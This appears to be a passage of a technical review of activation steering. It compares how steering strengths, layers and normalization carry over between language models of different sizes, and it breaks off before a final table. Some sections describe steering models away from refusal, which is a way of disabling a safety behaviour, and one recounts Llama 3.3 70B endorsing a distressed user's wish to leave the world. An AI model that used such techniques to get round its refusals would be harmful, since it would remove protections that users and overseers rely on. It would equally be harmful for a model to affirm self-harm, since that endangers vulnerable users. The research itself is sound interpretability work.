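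The table gives the results on 400 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, and on 128 harder problems from recent competitions. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Layer | η | Turn if perpendicular | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Tokens saved, competitions | Accuracy, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 45° | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
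| Qwen3-8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 37° | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 37° | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 56° | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The direction transferred well. On the MATH questions, it removed 88 to 92% of the paragraphs that opened with a doubt such as "Wait" at every model size. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers slightly longer, so the maps alone don't explain why the direction shortened them. Accuracy on MATH fell only slightly, but this offers limited reassurance because the three larger models solve at least 97.8% of these questions without steering. Every model lost accuracy on the competition problems.

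The strengths transferred less well. The tuned strength fell by a quarter from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and doubled from 30 to 235 billion. A user could not have predicted the value of 1.5 from any trend in these results.

The smaller of these changes may not mean much, because the effect levels off at high strengths. In a separate run on the same MATH questions, the 1.7B model saved 29.8% of tokens at η = 0.5 and 32.2% at η = 1. A search could therefore easily select 0.75 in one model and 1.0 in another by chance. The doubling is harder to attribute to chance, especially as the usable range above it is narrow. At η = 2, only a third above its tuned strength, the 235B model hit the token limit on 39% of its attempts at competition problems.

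Dilution doesn't explain the pattern. The four models have 7, 9, 13 and 26 layers after the steering layer, counting from zero. If their streams all grew by 4.5% per layer, the models would need strengths of 1.0, 1.09, 1.30 and 2.31 to match the final shares. But the tuned values for the two middle models are below 1.0.

The map could be part of the reason. If the mapped direction were 60 degrees away from the direction that would work best in the 235B model, only half of the added vector's length would lie along the best direction, and η = 1.5 would have the effect of 0.75. For the 8B and 30B models, Vitenko also built the direction using activations from the larger model and got nearly the same vector, with cosines of 0.96 and 0.95. This check still relied on fitted maps, and Vitenko didn't run it on the 235B model. The 235B model also ran with its weights compressed to 8 bits. A difference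 of means built inside each model would remove the uncertainty about the map, but Vitenko tested such a direction only up to 30 billion parameters.

VERS also can't show how much worse a raw coefficient would have been, because Vitenko gives a norm of about 900 for the 1.7B model but none for the larger ones. If the 235B model's norm were 2,700, for instance, the raw coefficient would have to rise from 900 to 4,050, and normalizing would reduce this 4.5-fold change to a 1.5-fold one. If the norm were 600, the raw coefficient would stay at 900, and normalizing would introduce a 1.5-fold change.

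### Why the same relative strength can have different effects

Relative strength measures how far steering turns the residual stream, but not how strongly later layers respond to a turn in that direction. That response can differ greatly between directions, even within one model.

Vitenko's tests on Qwen3-1.7B show this clearly, because they compared several unit vectors at the same layer. At η = 1, N cut the length of answers to a set of easy word problems by 42.9%. Three random vectors, also with the same norm as the stream, did little harm when added at paragraph breaks. They left the answers equally long or made them up to 18.9% longer, and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

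Reversing N had a far larger effect. On the development questions, −N at η = 1 more than tripled the length of the answers, and 55% of them hit the token limit, compared with 0.75% without steering. Some of this increase is intended, because −N encourages re-checking, which takes tokens. Still, −N clearly stops being usable at a much lower η than N does. Using the same selection rule for both, Vitenko chose η = 1 for N and η = 0.5 for an ordinary difference-of-means vector with the same purpose.

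If two vectors for the same behaviour in the same model need strengths that differ by a factor of two, a similar difference between models is unsurprising. A new vector built in a larger model may capture the behaviour more cleanly or less cleanly than the old one.

Researchers who normalize the coefficient still tune. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) remove from each steering vector the variation it shares with other concepts, scale the vector to length 1, and multiply it by a fraction of each token's norm. They used one fixed layer in each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B.

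Even so, they chose the strength separately for every concept by cross-validation, picking settings on some prompts and checking them on the rest. On the emotion and personality tests, they reported the strongest effect that kept fluency and relevance above 85%. Tuning each concept separately doesn't prove that one shared strength would have failed, because it also gave each competing method a fair chance.

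The theory explains why normalizing can't fix the damage at a given η. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For small strengths in their simplified model, they proved that steering raises cross-entropy by approximately

½Kα²

The constant K depends on how differently the vector affects the likely next words. If it raises some of them and lowers others, K is large. If it shifts them all equally, K is zero, because their probabilities don't change. Substituting α = η‖h‖/‖v‖ turns the damage into

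½K(‖h‖/‖v‖)²η²

The same η therefore does equal damage to two models only if K(‖h‖/‖v‖)² is the same in both, which the theorem does not guarantee. If this quantity is four times as large in one model, half the relative strength does the same damage there. The simplified model has no normalization layers, so this result suggests what could differ between real models but doesn't give a formula for their limits.

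At the other extreme, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in real transformers with normalization, the output depends only on the steering vector, and not on the prompt, as α grows without limit. This happens because normalization shrinks the original activation's share of the stream as the steering vector grows. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activation, the component along the original direction falls to 1/√(1 + η²) of its former size, which is 98% at η = 0.2, 71% at η = 1, 45% at η = 2 and 10% at η = 10. Text can break down long before the prompt stops affecting the output, as it did in the 235B model at η = 2.

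Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then choosing the value below it that best produces the target concept with an acceptable loss of quality. Measuring the norm in a new model gives a sensible starting point for that search, but finding the limit still requires generating text and checking it.

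## Can the strength be set token by token from the activations?

Several methods compute a separate strength for each token from its activation. In tests on models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, the best of them did much less damage to general ability than a fixed coefficient. The user still has to find a layer and tune a new setting, such as a target value or an angle, in place of the coefficient. These settings work better than a raw distance when the residual stream vectors are longer, but the same angle can do far more damage in a 70B model than in smaller ones.

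### Moving a token to a target or across a threshold

A fixed coefficient adds the same vector to every token's activation, including those that already point towards the wanted behaviour. Adaptive methods first measure how far each activation already lies in that direction. Most use the projection ρ = h · v̂, where h is the token's residual stream activation and v̂ is the unit steering vector.

Target projection, one of two methods that Herbster and colleagues introduced, moves every token below a threshold m to the same target T:

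h′ = h + (T − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

The rest of the stream is unchanged. The target is T = a₊ + ασ₊, where a₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of responses that show the behaviour. Herbster and colleagues get the direction and the threshold from logistic regression, a simple classifier trained to separate these responses from their opposites. The threshold is the projection at which the classifier gives both classes equal probability.

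Their other method, mirror projection, reflects the token across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

With α = 1, a token ends up as far above the threshold as it was below it. A larger α pushes it further.

Suppose v̂ is (1, 0) and the threshold is 2. Responses that show the behaviour have an average projection of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the opposite responses average −1. For target projection with α = 2, the target is 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. A token whose stream is (1, 10) has a projection of 1, which is below the threshold, so target projection adds 5 and gives (6, 10). Mirror projection with α = 1 adds 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 and gives (3, 10). A fixed coefficient of 1 adds the gap between the two averages, which is 6, and gives (7, 10).

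The table shows the projections of four tokens after each intervention, with the amount added in brackets.

| Projection before steering | Fixed coefficient | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 (+6) | 6 (+8) | 6 (+8) |
| 1 | 7 (+6) | 6 (+5) | 3 (+2) |
| 1.9 | 7.9 (+6) | 6 (+4.1) | 2.1 (+0.2) |
| 3 | 9 (+6) | 3 (0) | 3 (0) |

The two adaptive methods differ most on the third token. It is just below the threshold, so mirror projection barely changes it, but target projection still moves it to 6.

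Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues use to keep models in the Assistant persona, is target projection with the target at the threshold itself. It raises low projections to a floor, which they set at the 25th percentile of the projections in a sample of responses, and leaves the others unchanged. In one simulated conversation, a distressed user told Llama 3.3 70B about wanting to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. With capping, it gently suggested connecting with other people. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues' capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen3 32B, which is later than the middle layer where they steered that model with a fixed vector.

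### Results at 27 and 70 billion parameters

Herbster and colleagues compared the fixed coefficient with both projection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, again under harmful system prompts. They tested honesty, compassion and a third trait, non-toxicity, for which the prompt told the model to insult people. Non-toxicity is a fairer test because they had developed their methods on the other two traits.

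Each entry in the table is the trait score out of 100 at the method's best setting, with coherence in brackets.

| Model | Trait | Bad prompt, no steering | Fixed coefficient | Target projection | Mirror projection | Good prompt, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | 24 (94) | 75 (89) | 77 (87) | 62 (89) | 93 (95) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Compassion | 25 (88) | 78 (87) | 75 (91) | 71 (95) | 81 (94) |
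| Llama 3.3 70B | Non-toxicity | 20 (86) | 85 (91) | 83 (94) | 79 (91) | 89 (94) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Honesty | 31 (94) | 80 (93) | 66 (92) | 54 (93) | 94 (95) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Compassion | 20 (91) | 71 (95) | 77 (95) | 78 (95) | 83 (95) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Non-toxicity | 21 (91) | 86 (92) | 92 (94) | 93 (95) | 92 (94) |

On these scores alone, adaptive strength has no clear advantage. The fixed coefficient restored far more honesty in Qwen than either projection method did, and mirror projection was the weakest on all three traits in Llama. Honesty is probably hard for the projection methods because honest and dishonest responses overlap along the steering direction, especially in Qwen, so a threshold separates them poorly.

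The results change when the steered model is tested on a different task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama scores 82.2% without steering. With mirror projection, it scored 78.9% when steered for honesty and 82.1% when steered for compassion. The fixed coefficient lowered the score by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion.

Target projection lost only 4 points when steering for compassion, but 16 when steering for honesty, which is worse than the fixed coefficient. Herbster and colleagues traced this to the threshold. In Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions projects below or near the honesty threshold, so target projection treats it as dishonest and pushes it to a distant target. Mirror projection adds little to tokens near the threshold, which would explain why it did less harm. In Qwen, target projection lost at most about 2.5 points for either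 trait. These results are a reason to check where ordinary text falls relative to the threshold in a new model, as well as the examples used to set it.

Away from its best setting, the fixed coefficient fails quickly. When steering Llama for compassion, its best α is 2. At 4 and above, responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and at the highest coefficients MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the score for guessing among four options. When steering for non-toxicity, Herbster and colleagues had a judge compare Llama's answers to ordinary requests with those of the unsteered model, so that 50% would mean no loss. The steered model won 37% of the time at α = 1, 6% at α = 3 and 1% at α = 4. Over their whole ranges of coefficients, target projection stayed between 44% and 51% and mirror projection between 49% and 53%. (They ran this comparison at layer 29 but measured non-toxicity at layer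 26, so the costs and benefits don't line up exactly.)

Part of this robustness comes from the choice of coefficients. Raising the fixed coefficient from 1 to 5 makes the added vector five times as long, but the total change to the activations stayed roughly level across the ranges tried for the projection methods. These tests therefore show that it is hard to steer too strongly by accident with the projection methods, but not that those methods would tolerate an equally large change.

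Over ten turns with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within Llama's responses rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed coefficient but stayed stable under mirror projection. The projection calculations themselves didn't noticeably slow Llama, which took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without them.

Herbster and colleagues still searched for the best layer separately for each method. They saved effort on coefficients by reusing one short list per method for every trait: 1 to 5 for the fixed coefficient, 0 to 36 in steps of 6 for target projection, and 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5 for mirror projection.

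The best settings came from the same sweep that produced the scores, which could inflate the scores for all three methods. MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, provides a check. With the settings unchanged, Llama's MASK score rose from 53.6% to 77.1% with the fixed coefficient, 81.2% with target projection and 75.5% with mirror projection.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

In these methods, a threshold determines which tokens to steer and helps determine how strongly. Some of the benefit may come simply from steering fewer tokens.

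*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strength fixed and adapts only which tokens are steered. The simpler of its two methods steers the tokens with the lowest projections, with the threshold set so that a chosen share of tokens gets the vector. The second also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short, so it steers more often during a sustained drift than after a single stray token. Among methods that steered the same share of tokens, these two changed behaviour the most and best preserved fluency. But the strength, α, is a fixed distance, so a user would still have to rescale it for a model with longer residual-stream vectors.

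Steering can work when applied to very few tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation, often with just one token, and did less damage to general ability. It was competitive with methods that adapt the strength, and sometimes better.

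The results depend on which tokens get the vector as well as how many. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, and not the prompt, honesty fell from 75 to 38 with the fixed coefficient and from 77 to 42 with target projection. Their harmful instructions were in the prompt, so steering the prompt's tokens probably weakened them before the model began to answer.

### Giving every token the same angle

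A token's projection ρ can be large because its activation h points towards the behaviour or because h is long. The cosine of the angle between h and v̂, c = ρ/‖h‖, depends only on direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, call this cosine the concept score and compare two ways of bringing every token to the same score, γ.

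The first is a rotation that keeps the norm:

h′ = ‖h‖(γv̂ + √(1 − γ²)û)

where û is the direction of the part of h that is perpendicular to v̂. The other is ordinary addition, h′ = h + αv̂, with α solved separately for each token. Addition leaves the perpendicular part alone, and that part has length ‖h‖√(1 − c²). For the cosine to equal γ, the component along v̂ must be γ/√(1 − γ²) times this length. The stream already has c‖h‖ in that direction, so the coefficient has to supply the difference:

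α = ‖h‖(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

With γ = 0.3 and a stream of length 40, a token perpendicular to v̂ needs α = 12.6, a token with a score of 0.1 needs 8.5, and one at −0.1 needs 16.5. If the stream's length is 90, as in the larger model of the earlier example, the perpendicular token needs 28.3, so the formula corrects for the norm automatically. Unlike the threshold methods, both of these methods also lower a token's score if it is already above γ.

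The two results point in the same direction and differ only in length. Addition makes the stream longer by a factor of √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). For a perpendicular token, the increase is 5% at γ = 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7.

Aparin and Gaintseva studied what the angle and the norm each do in seven models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, using steering directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations. Scaling every activation to length 1 changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the norm were between 45% and 58% accurate, which is close to guessing. The direction of an activation therefore encodes these concepts, and its norm carries almost no information about them.

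They then held the angle fixed and changed the norm. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on unrelated Wikipedia text. Each value is a multiple of the perplexity without steering, so 1 would mean no damage.

| Concept score γ | Seven models, norm kept | Seven models, norm × 1.2 | Llama 3.1 70B, norm kept | Llama 3.1 70B, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
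| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.96 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 19.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 453.1 | 281.6 |

Increasing the residual stream's norm by 20% hardly changed the steering effect. At γ = 0.5, for example, the average gain on the target tasks was 6.7 points with the original norm and 7.3 with the larger one. At high scores, the larger norm nearly halved the damage, so rotations that discard the change in norm give up something useful when steering is strong. But a model whose perplexity has risen 80-fold is no more usable than one whose perplexity has risen 150-fold. At γ = 0.3 and below, where the text might still be good enough to use, it makes little difference whether the norm is kept or increased.

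The stability of steering doesn't come from preserving the activation norm. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector and then rescaled the result to its original length, the rescaling barely changed the outcome. Rotating every token's activation by the same angle also preserves the norm, but at high strengths it caused much more damage than the rescaled addition.

The benefit of a longer stream is puzzling, because RMSNorm gives the next layer the same input whatever the norm. Lengthening the stream doesn't change its direction, so the concept and everything else stay in the same proportions. This counts against Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion that at a fixed norm a strong concept leaves less room for other information. The norm matters only once the next layer adds its output, which rotates a long stream less than a short one. After a large steering rotation, later layers receive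 an unusual input and may produce harmful outputs, which a longer stream would dilute.

The last two columns matter most for moving settings between models. At γ = 0.5 with the norm kept, the damage was 19.2 in the 70B model, against an average of 8.0 for all seven models, including the 70B. Matching the angle removes differences in norm, but the larger model was still damaged more. One reason for caution is that every model was steered at 75% of its depth, without searching for a better layer. In the 70B model that is layer 60, about twice as deep as the layers where Herbster and colleagues got their best results in a later Llama of the same size.

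A related method, COAST, also keeps the norm and targets a set cosine. It uses the pattern of variation in ordinary activations to find the least disruptive way to reach that cosine (*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, 2026). The user still chooses the cosine.

### Rotating the stream at selected layers

A fixed coefficient is especially awkward for steering at several layers at once, because activation norms grow unevenly across layers. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that norms in Qwen2.5 7B rise quickly in the early layers, level off in the middle and climb steeply near the output. A rotation turns the residual stream by the same angle regardless of its norm, so it needs no correction from layer to layer.

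An earlier method, Angular Steering, rotates every token's activation at every layer within a plane that contains the steering direction. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive projection on that direction. Selective Steering rotates every token's activation, but only at some layers. Dang and Ngo used all three methods to steer eight models away from refusal, then tested how much general ability the models retained. The table gives the percentage of 100 school-level word problems that each model solved.

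| Model | No steering | Every token and layer | Tokens chosen by projection | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43 | 12 | 35 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80 | 46 | 81 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 64 | 88 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88 | 0 | 85 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70 | 0 | 8 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 0 | 93 | 93 |

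Within the Llama and Qwen families, uniform rotation did the most damage to the smallest models. Size doesn't fully explain the damage, though, because Gemma 2 9B collapsed as completely as the 2B model.

Choosing tokens by their projection prevented most of this damage, except in Gemma 2 2B. But each score comes from the angle where that method worked best. Averaged over all angles, 51% of four-word sequences in Gemma 2 9B's text were repeats with selected tokens, compared with 15% with selected layers and 99% with uniform rotation. With selected layers, perplexity never crossed Dang and Ngo's limit for unstable text in any of the eight models.

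Dang and Ngo partly blame the collapse on the formula for Angular Steering, which they say changes the norm. It doesn't. If the stream has coordinates (a, b) in the plane, the formula replaces them with

√(a² + b²) · (cos θ, sin θ)

which has the same length. With (3, 4) and θ = 0, the result is (5, 0). The vector has changed, but its length is still 5. The real difference is that Angular Steering turns every token to the angle θ, while Selective Steering turns each token by θ from wherever it starts. Dang and Ngo compared the two formulas using the same θ, chosen to suit their own, so the poor result for the earlier formula isn't evidence that the norm matters. A likelier cause of the collapse is the rotation at every layer, which keeps overwriting whatever the layers in between have computed in that plane.

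To select layers, Dang and Ngo average the activations for each of the two sets of prompts, project both averages onto one shared direction, and steer the layers where the projections have opposite signs. This takes about two minutes for a 7B model and requires no generated text, so it could shorten a layer search. But the rule depends on where zero falls, so a layer with projected averages of 1 and −1 qualifies while one with 12 and 4 does not, even though 12 and 4 are further apart. Dang and Ngo tested the rule on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and in all of them the user still had to choose θ.

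### Do the remaining settings carry over?

If a larger model differed from a smaller one only in having longer activations, its remeasured projections, thresholds and targets would grow in proportion, so the same α would give the same relative strength, as it does with a raw difference of means. Angles wouldn't change. A coefficient set as a fraction of each token's norm would also carry over, which is why Xenos and colleagues used one for their three models.

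The table lists what the user still has to set for each method.

| Method | Settings that remain | Unit of the strength | Strength unaffected by a longer stream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target projection | Layer, threshold, α | Standard deviations of the projections | Yes, after measuring them again |
| Mirror projection | Layer, threshold, α | Multiples of the distance to the threshold | Yes, after measuring the threshold again |
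| Activation capping | Layers, percentile | Rank among sample projections | Yes, after measuring them again |
| Fixed strength on selected tokens | Layer, share of tokens, α | Distance | No |
| Rotation or addition to a set score | Layer, γ | Cosine of an angle | Yes |
| Selective Steering | θ (layers follow from the sign rule) | Degrees | Yes |

Herbster and colleagues' results come closest to testing whether the projection settings transfer. Target projection worked best with α = 36 for honesty and 24 for compassion and non-toxicity in both Llama and Qwen. The best α for mirror projection was 4 in every case except compassion in Llama, where it was 3. The fixed coefficient, measured in units of the gap between the two averages, rose from 4 to 5 for honesty and from 2 to 3 for compassion, and stayed at 3 for non-toxicity.

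The agreement between the two models is limited evidence that a setting transfers. For honesty, the best α for both projection methods was the highest value tested in both models, so the true best values could be higher and quite different from each other. When Herbster and colleagues steered only generated tokens, the best target setting for compassion was 24 in Llama and 36 in Qwen. Since neither model is small, the comparison also doesn't show that a value tuned at 7 billion parameters would work at 70 billion.

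The unit also depends on the length of the example responses, because it is the standard deviation of whole-response averages, which vary much less than single tokens. If tokens varied independently, the average of a 400-token response would have one-twentieth of a single token's standard deviation, so a target 36 units above the average would be only 1.8 token standard deviations above it. Longer example responses would make the unit smaller still, so a user who copies α should also keep the example responses about the same length.

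Thresholds can fail even without a change of model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that capping thresholds measured on English text don't transfer to other languages in Qwen3 32B. If a language's ordinary activations fall below the English threshold, capping changes them even when the model is behaving normally.

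## Why do settings tuned on 7B models often fail on larger ones?

Settings tuned on a 7B model most likely fail on a larger one because the same layer number and coefficient produce a different intervention there. Larger models may also be harder to steer, though the evidence for that is weak. One study found weaker steering in larger Llama 2 models, but a later study of 17 models found significant effects at every size up to 72 billion parameters. Models of the same size can also need very different settings, so size may not be the cause when settings fail on a larger model.

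### Does steering get weaker as models grow?

Ali and colleagues steered the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B towards and away from refusal. Each test question offered two answers to a request, one refusing and one complying. The researchers added the vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the model's choices changed. The largest change over all layers was smaller in the larger models, and they fitted a curve to it:

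y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the largest effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B.

The experiment's three models are a weak basis for a scaling law. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so the curve can pass through all three results without being right about any other model. If y is a change in probability, it can't exceed 1, but the curve goes above 1 for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters. The curve is also flat beyond 70 billion parameters, so even if it were correct, it wouldn't predict that a model with 400 billion parameters would be harder to steer than Llama 2 70B.

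About 92% of the drop comes between 7B and 13B. This fits badly with Ali and colleagues' suggestion that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. They found that steering works best about 40% of the way through the model, which leaves about 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. If later layers drowned out the vector, most of the loss should come between 13B and 70B, where their number doubles.

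Steering strength could explain the drop instead. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the average length of the differences between paired examples, without accounting for the length of the residual stream. They searched over layers but not coefficients. If those differences grew more slowly than the residual stream as model size increased, η was lower in the larger models, and the effect would shrink even if all three models responded equally to the same η.

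The way Ali and colleagues scored the effect could also make a more confident model look harder to steer. Suppose a vector lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 in two models. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying.) A model that starts with a 70% chance of refusing drops to 46%, a change of 24 points, while one that starts at 95% drops to 87%, a change of less than 8 points. Ali and colleagues note that safety training had already pushed these models towards refusal, and suggest this is why steering away from refusal had the larger effect at every size. If that training left the larger models more certain, the same change in log-odds would change their probabilities less.

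### Measuring the same effect in 17 models

Wu and colleagues steered models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards single concepts. Each steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on sentences about a concept and on neutral sentences.

They first added the unscaled vectors with the same coefficient in every model and recorded the probability of the concept's first token. The effect rose steadily from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, the opposite of the trend in Llama 2. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient was more than twice as strong in some models as in others. Wu and colleagues point out that unscaled vectors can make the effect appear to rise or fall with model size.

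They then used a stricter test with three conditions. The vector for Paris, for instance, had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the vector for Tokyo had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. They scaled every vector to the length of the stream and steered all five Qwen3 models at two thirds of their depth with η = 1. The share of concepts that passed varied widely, as the table shows.

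Finally, they chose the settings for each model by held-out selection. They tried 15 combinations of three relative depths and five strengths, chose the best on 18 of 24 concepts, and scored it on the other six. They repeated this until they had scored every concept. The last column of the table gives the average increase in the log-probability of the target's words relative to those of the paired concept.

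| Model | Pass rate, fixed settings | Pass rate, held-out selection | Average effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

As the fixed settings show, copying one relative depth and one relative strength through a whole model family can lead to low pass rates. Wu and colleagues attribute these rates mainly to the layer, which was too shallow for every model, and less to the strength. Some of the variation is probably chance. The rates are all multiples of one eighth, which matches the eight concepts in the first version of the test, so a rate of 0.25 means two concepts passed.

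With held-out selection, the effect was significantly above zero at every model size. It rose by 0.31 per doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), which is not a significant trend and is small next to the average effect of about 12.

But that interval understates the uncertainty about size. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five separately trained models, which differ a great deal for reasons other than size. A straight line through the five averages in the table has almost the same slope, but accounting for the scatter among the models widens the interval to about −3.7 to +4.3, so the trend could be a large rise or a large fall. Wu and colleagues also call their test underpowered and estimate that ruling out a trend of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

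To find out which measurement choice had produced the original rising trend, they kept the Paris-against-Tokyo score and tested all four combinations of unscaled or scaled vectors with fixed or held-out settings. None showed a significant trend. Even unscaled vectors with fixed settings gave a slope of only +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the false trend required three choices together (unscaled vectors, fixed settings and the first-token score) and that correcting any one of them removes it. But all four combinations used the corrected score, so the experiment can't show whether scaling the vectors alone would have been enough. The first-token score may have caused much of the problem, because it rises when a vector makes all cities more likely, even if the vector doesn't favour Paris.

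Wu and colleagues limit their finding of no significant trend to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also found significant effects in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but these effects were often weaker than in a smaller related model.

| Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.1 | Qwen3-32B | 4.9 |
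| Ministral 8B | 7.0 | Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0 | Gemma 2 27B | 22.9 |

These pairs aren't a fair comparison, because Wu and colleagues tried only six combinations of depth and strength on each of the larger models, leaving out relative depths of 0.4 and 0.6 and strengths of 0.25 and 4. The missing depths probably mattered little, since the full search selected 0.8, the deepest option in both lists, for every Qwen3 model it covered. The missing strengths could have mattered more. Compressing the weights probably doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-32B gave similar effects with and without compression (4.9 and 4.3). Concept steering clearly works at 70 billion parameters, but it may be weaker than in smaller models.

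### Do large models recover from steering?

A large model could also respond to the vector at first and then recover. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They gave five models 38 prompts asking them to explain topics from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated concept. In one answer, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, even though the researchers were still adding the vector.

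A second language model split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. McKenzie and colleagues counted a recovery when the last attempt scored higher than the first.

| Model | Steering layer | Relative depth | Later layers | Answers with a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 0.62 | 9 | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | 12 | Under 1% |
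| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 0.62 | 15 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 0.48 | 23 | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 0.41 | 46 | 3.8% |

Mismatched units can't explain the gap, because McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each concept in each model until the first attempt scored about 30 on average. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The choice of layer could explain part of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at the shallowest relative depth, which left by far the most layers to correct the disturbance. They chose layer 33 over layer 50 after seeing results, partly because its recoveries were easier to interpret. For Gemma 2 27B, they also chose the layer with more recoveries, but the model still recovered in fewer than 1% of its answers, so steering near the middle is not enough to produce recoveries in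 every model. The closest comparison would be to steer Llama 3.1 8B near layer 13, which they didn't do. They say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model off-topic openings, it started over 7 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same prompts, the steered model started over only 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

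Earlier on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement after a restart, and the cause of the rest is unclear. McKenzie and colleagues scored steered continuations and found an average of 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the steered model's own correction.

Even in the 70B model, these recoveries are too rare to explain why a setting fails on most prompts. Herbster and colleagues steered the same model towards honesty and compassion with large effects. The concepts McKenzie and colleagues used were also easy to notice, because they were concrete topics unrelated to the question. An answer steered towards honesty stays on topic, so the model may be less likely to start over. However, McKenzie and colleagues' judge counted only explicit restarts and would have missed a gradual return to the topic.

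Prompts can make recovery more common. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic, its recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Someone who changes the model and the system prompt together could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of model size.

### How much do models of the same size differ?

Models of the same size can need coefficients that differ by a factor of about six. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, compared steering methods on four base models (models without chat training) with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For most existing methods, they used strength ranges from earlier work, which had found a different range for each model. They also tried a strength of 1 and kept the best result.

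Their own method, COBRAS, rotates each activation without changing its length. Its strength is a multiple of the angle between the activation and the direction of the desired behaviour, and the method reduces this strength for activations that already point that way. The table gives the strengths that worked best on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. The last column shows how much contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference of means, increased the share of answers both truthful and informative.

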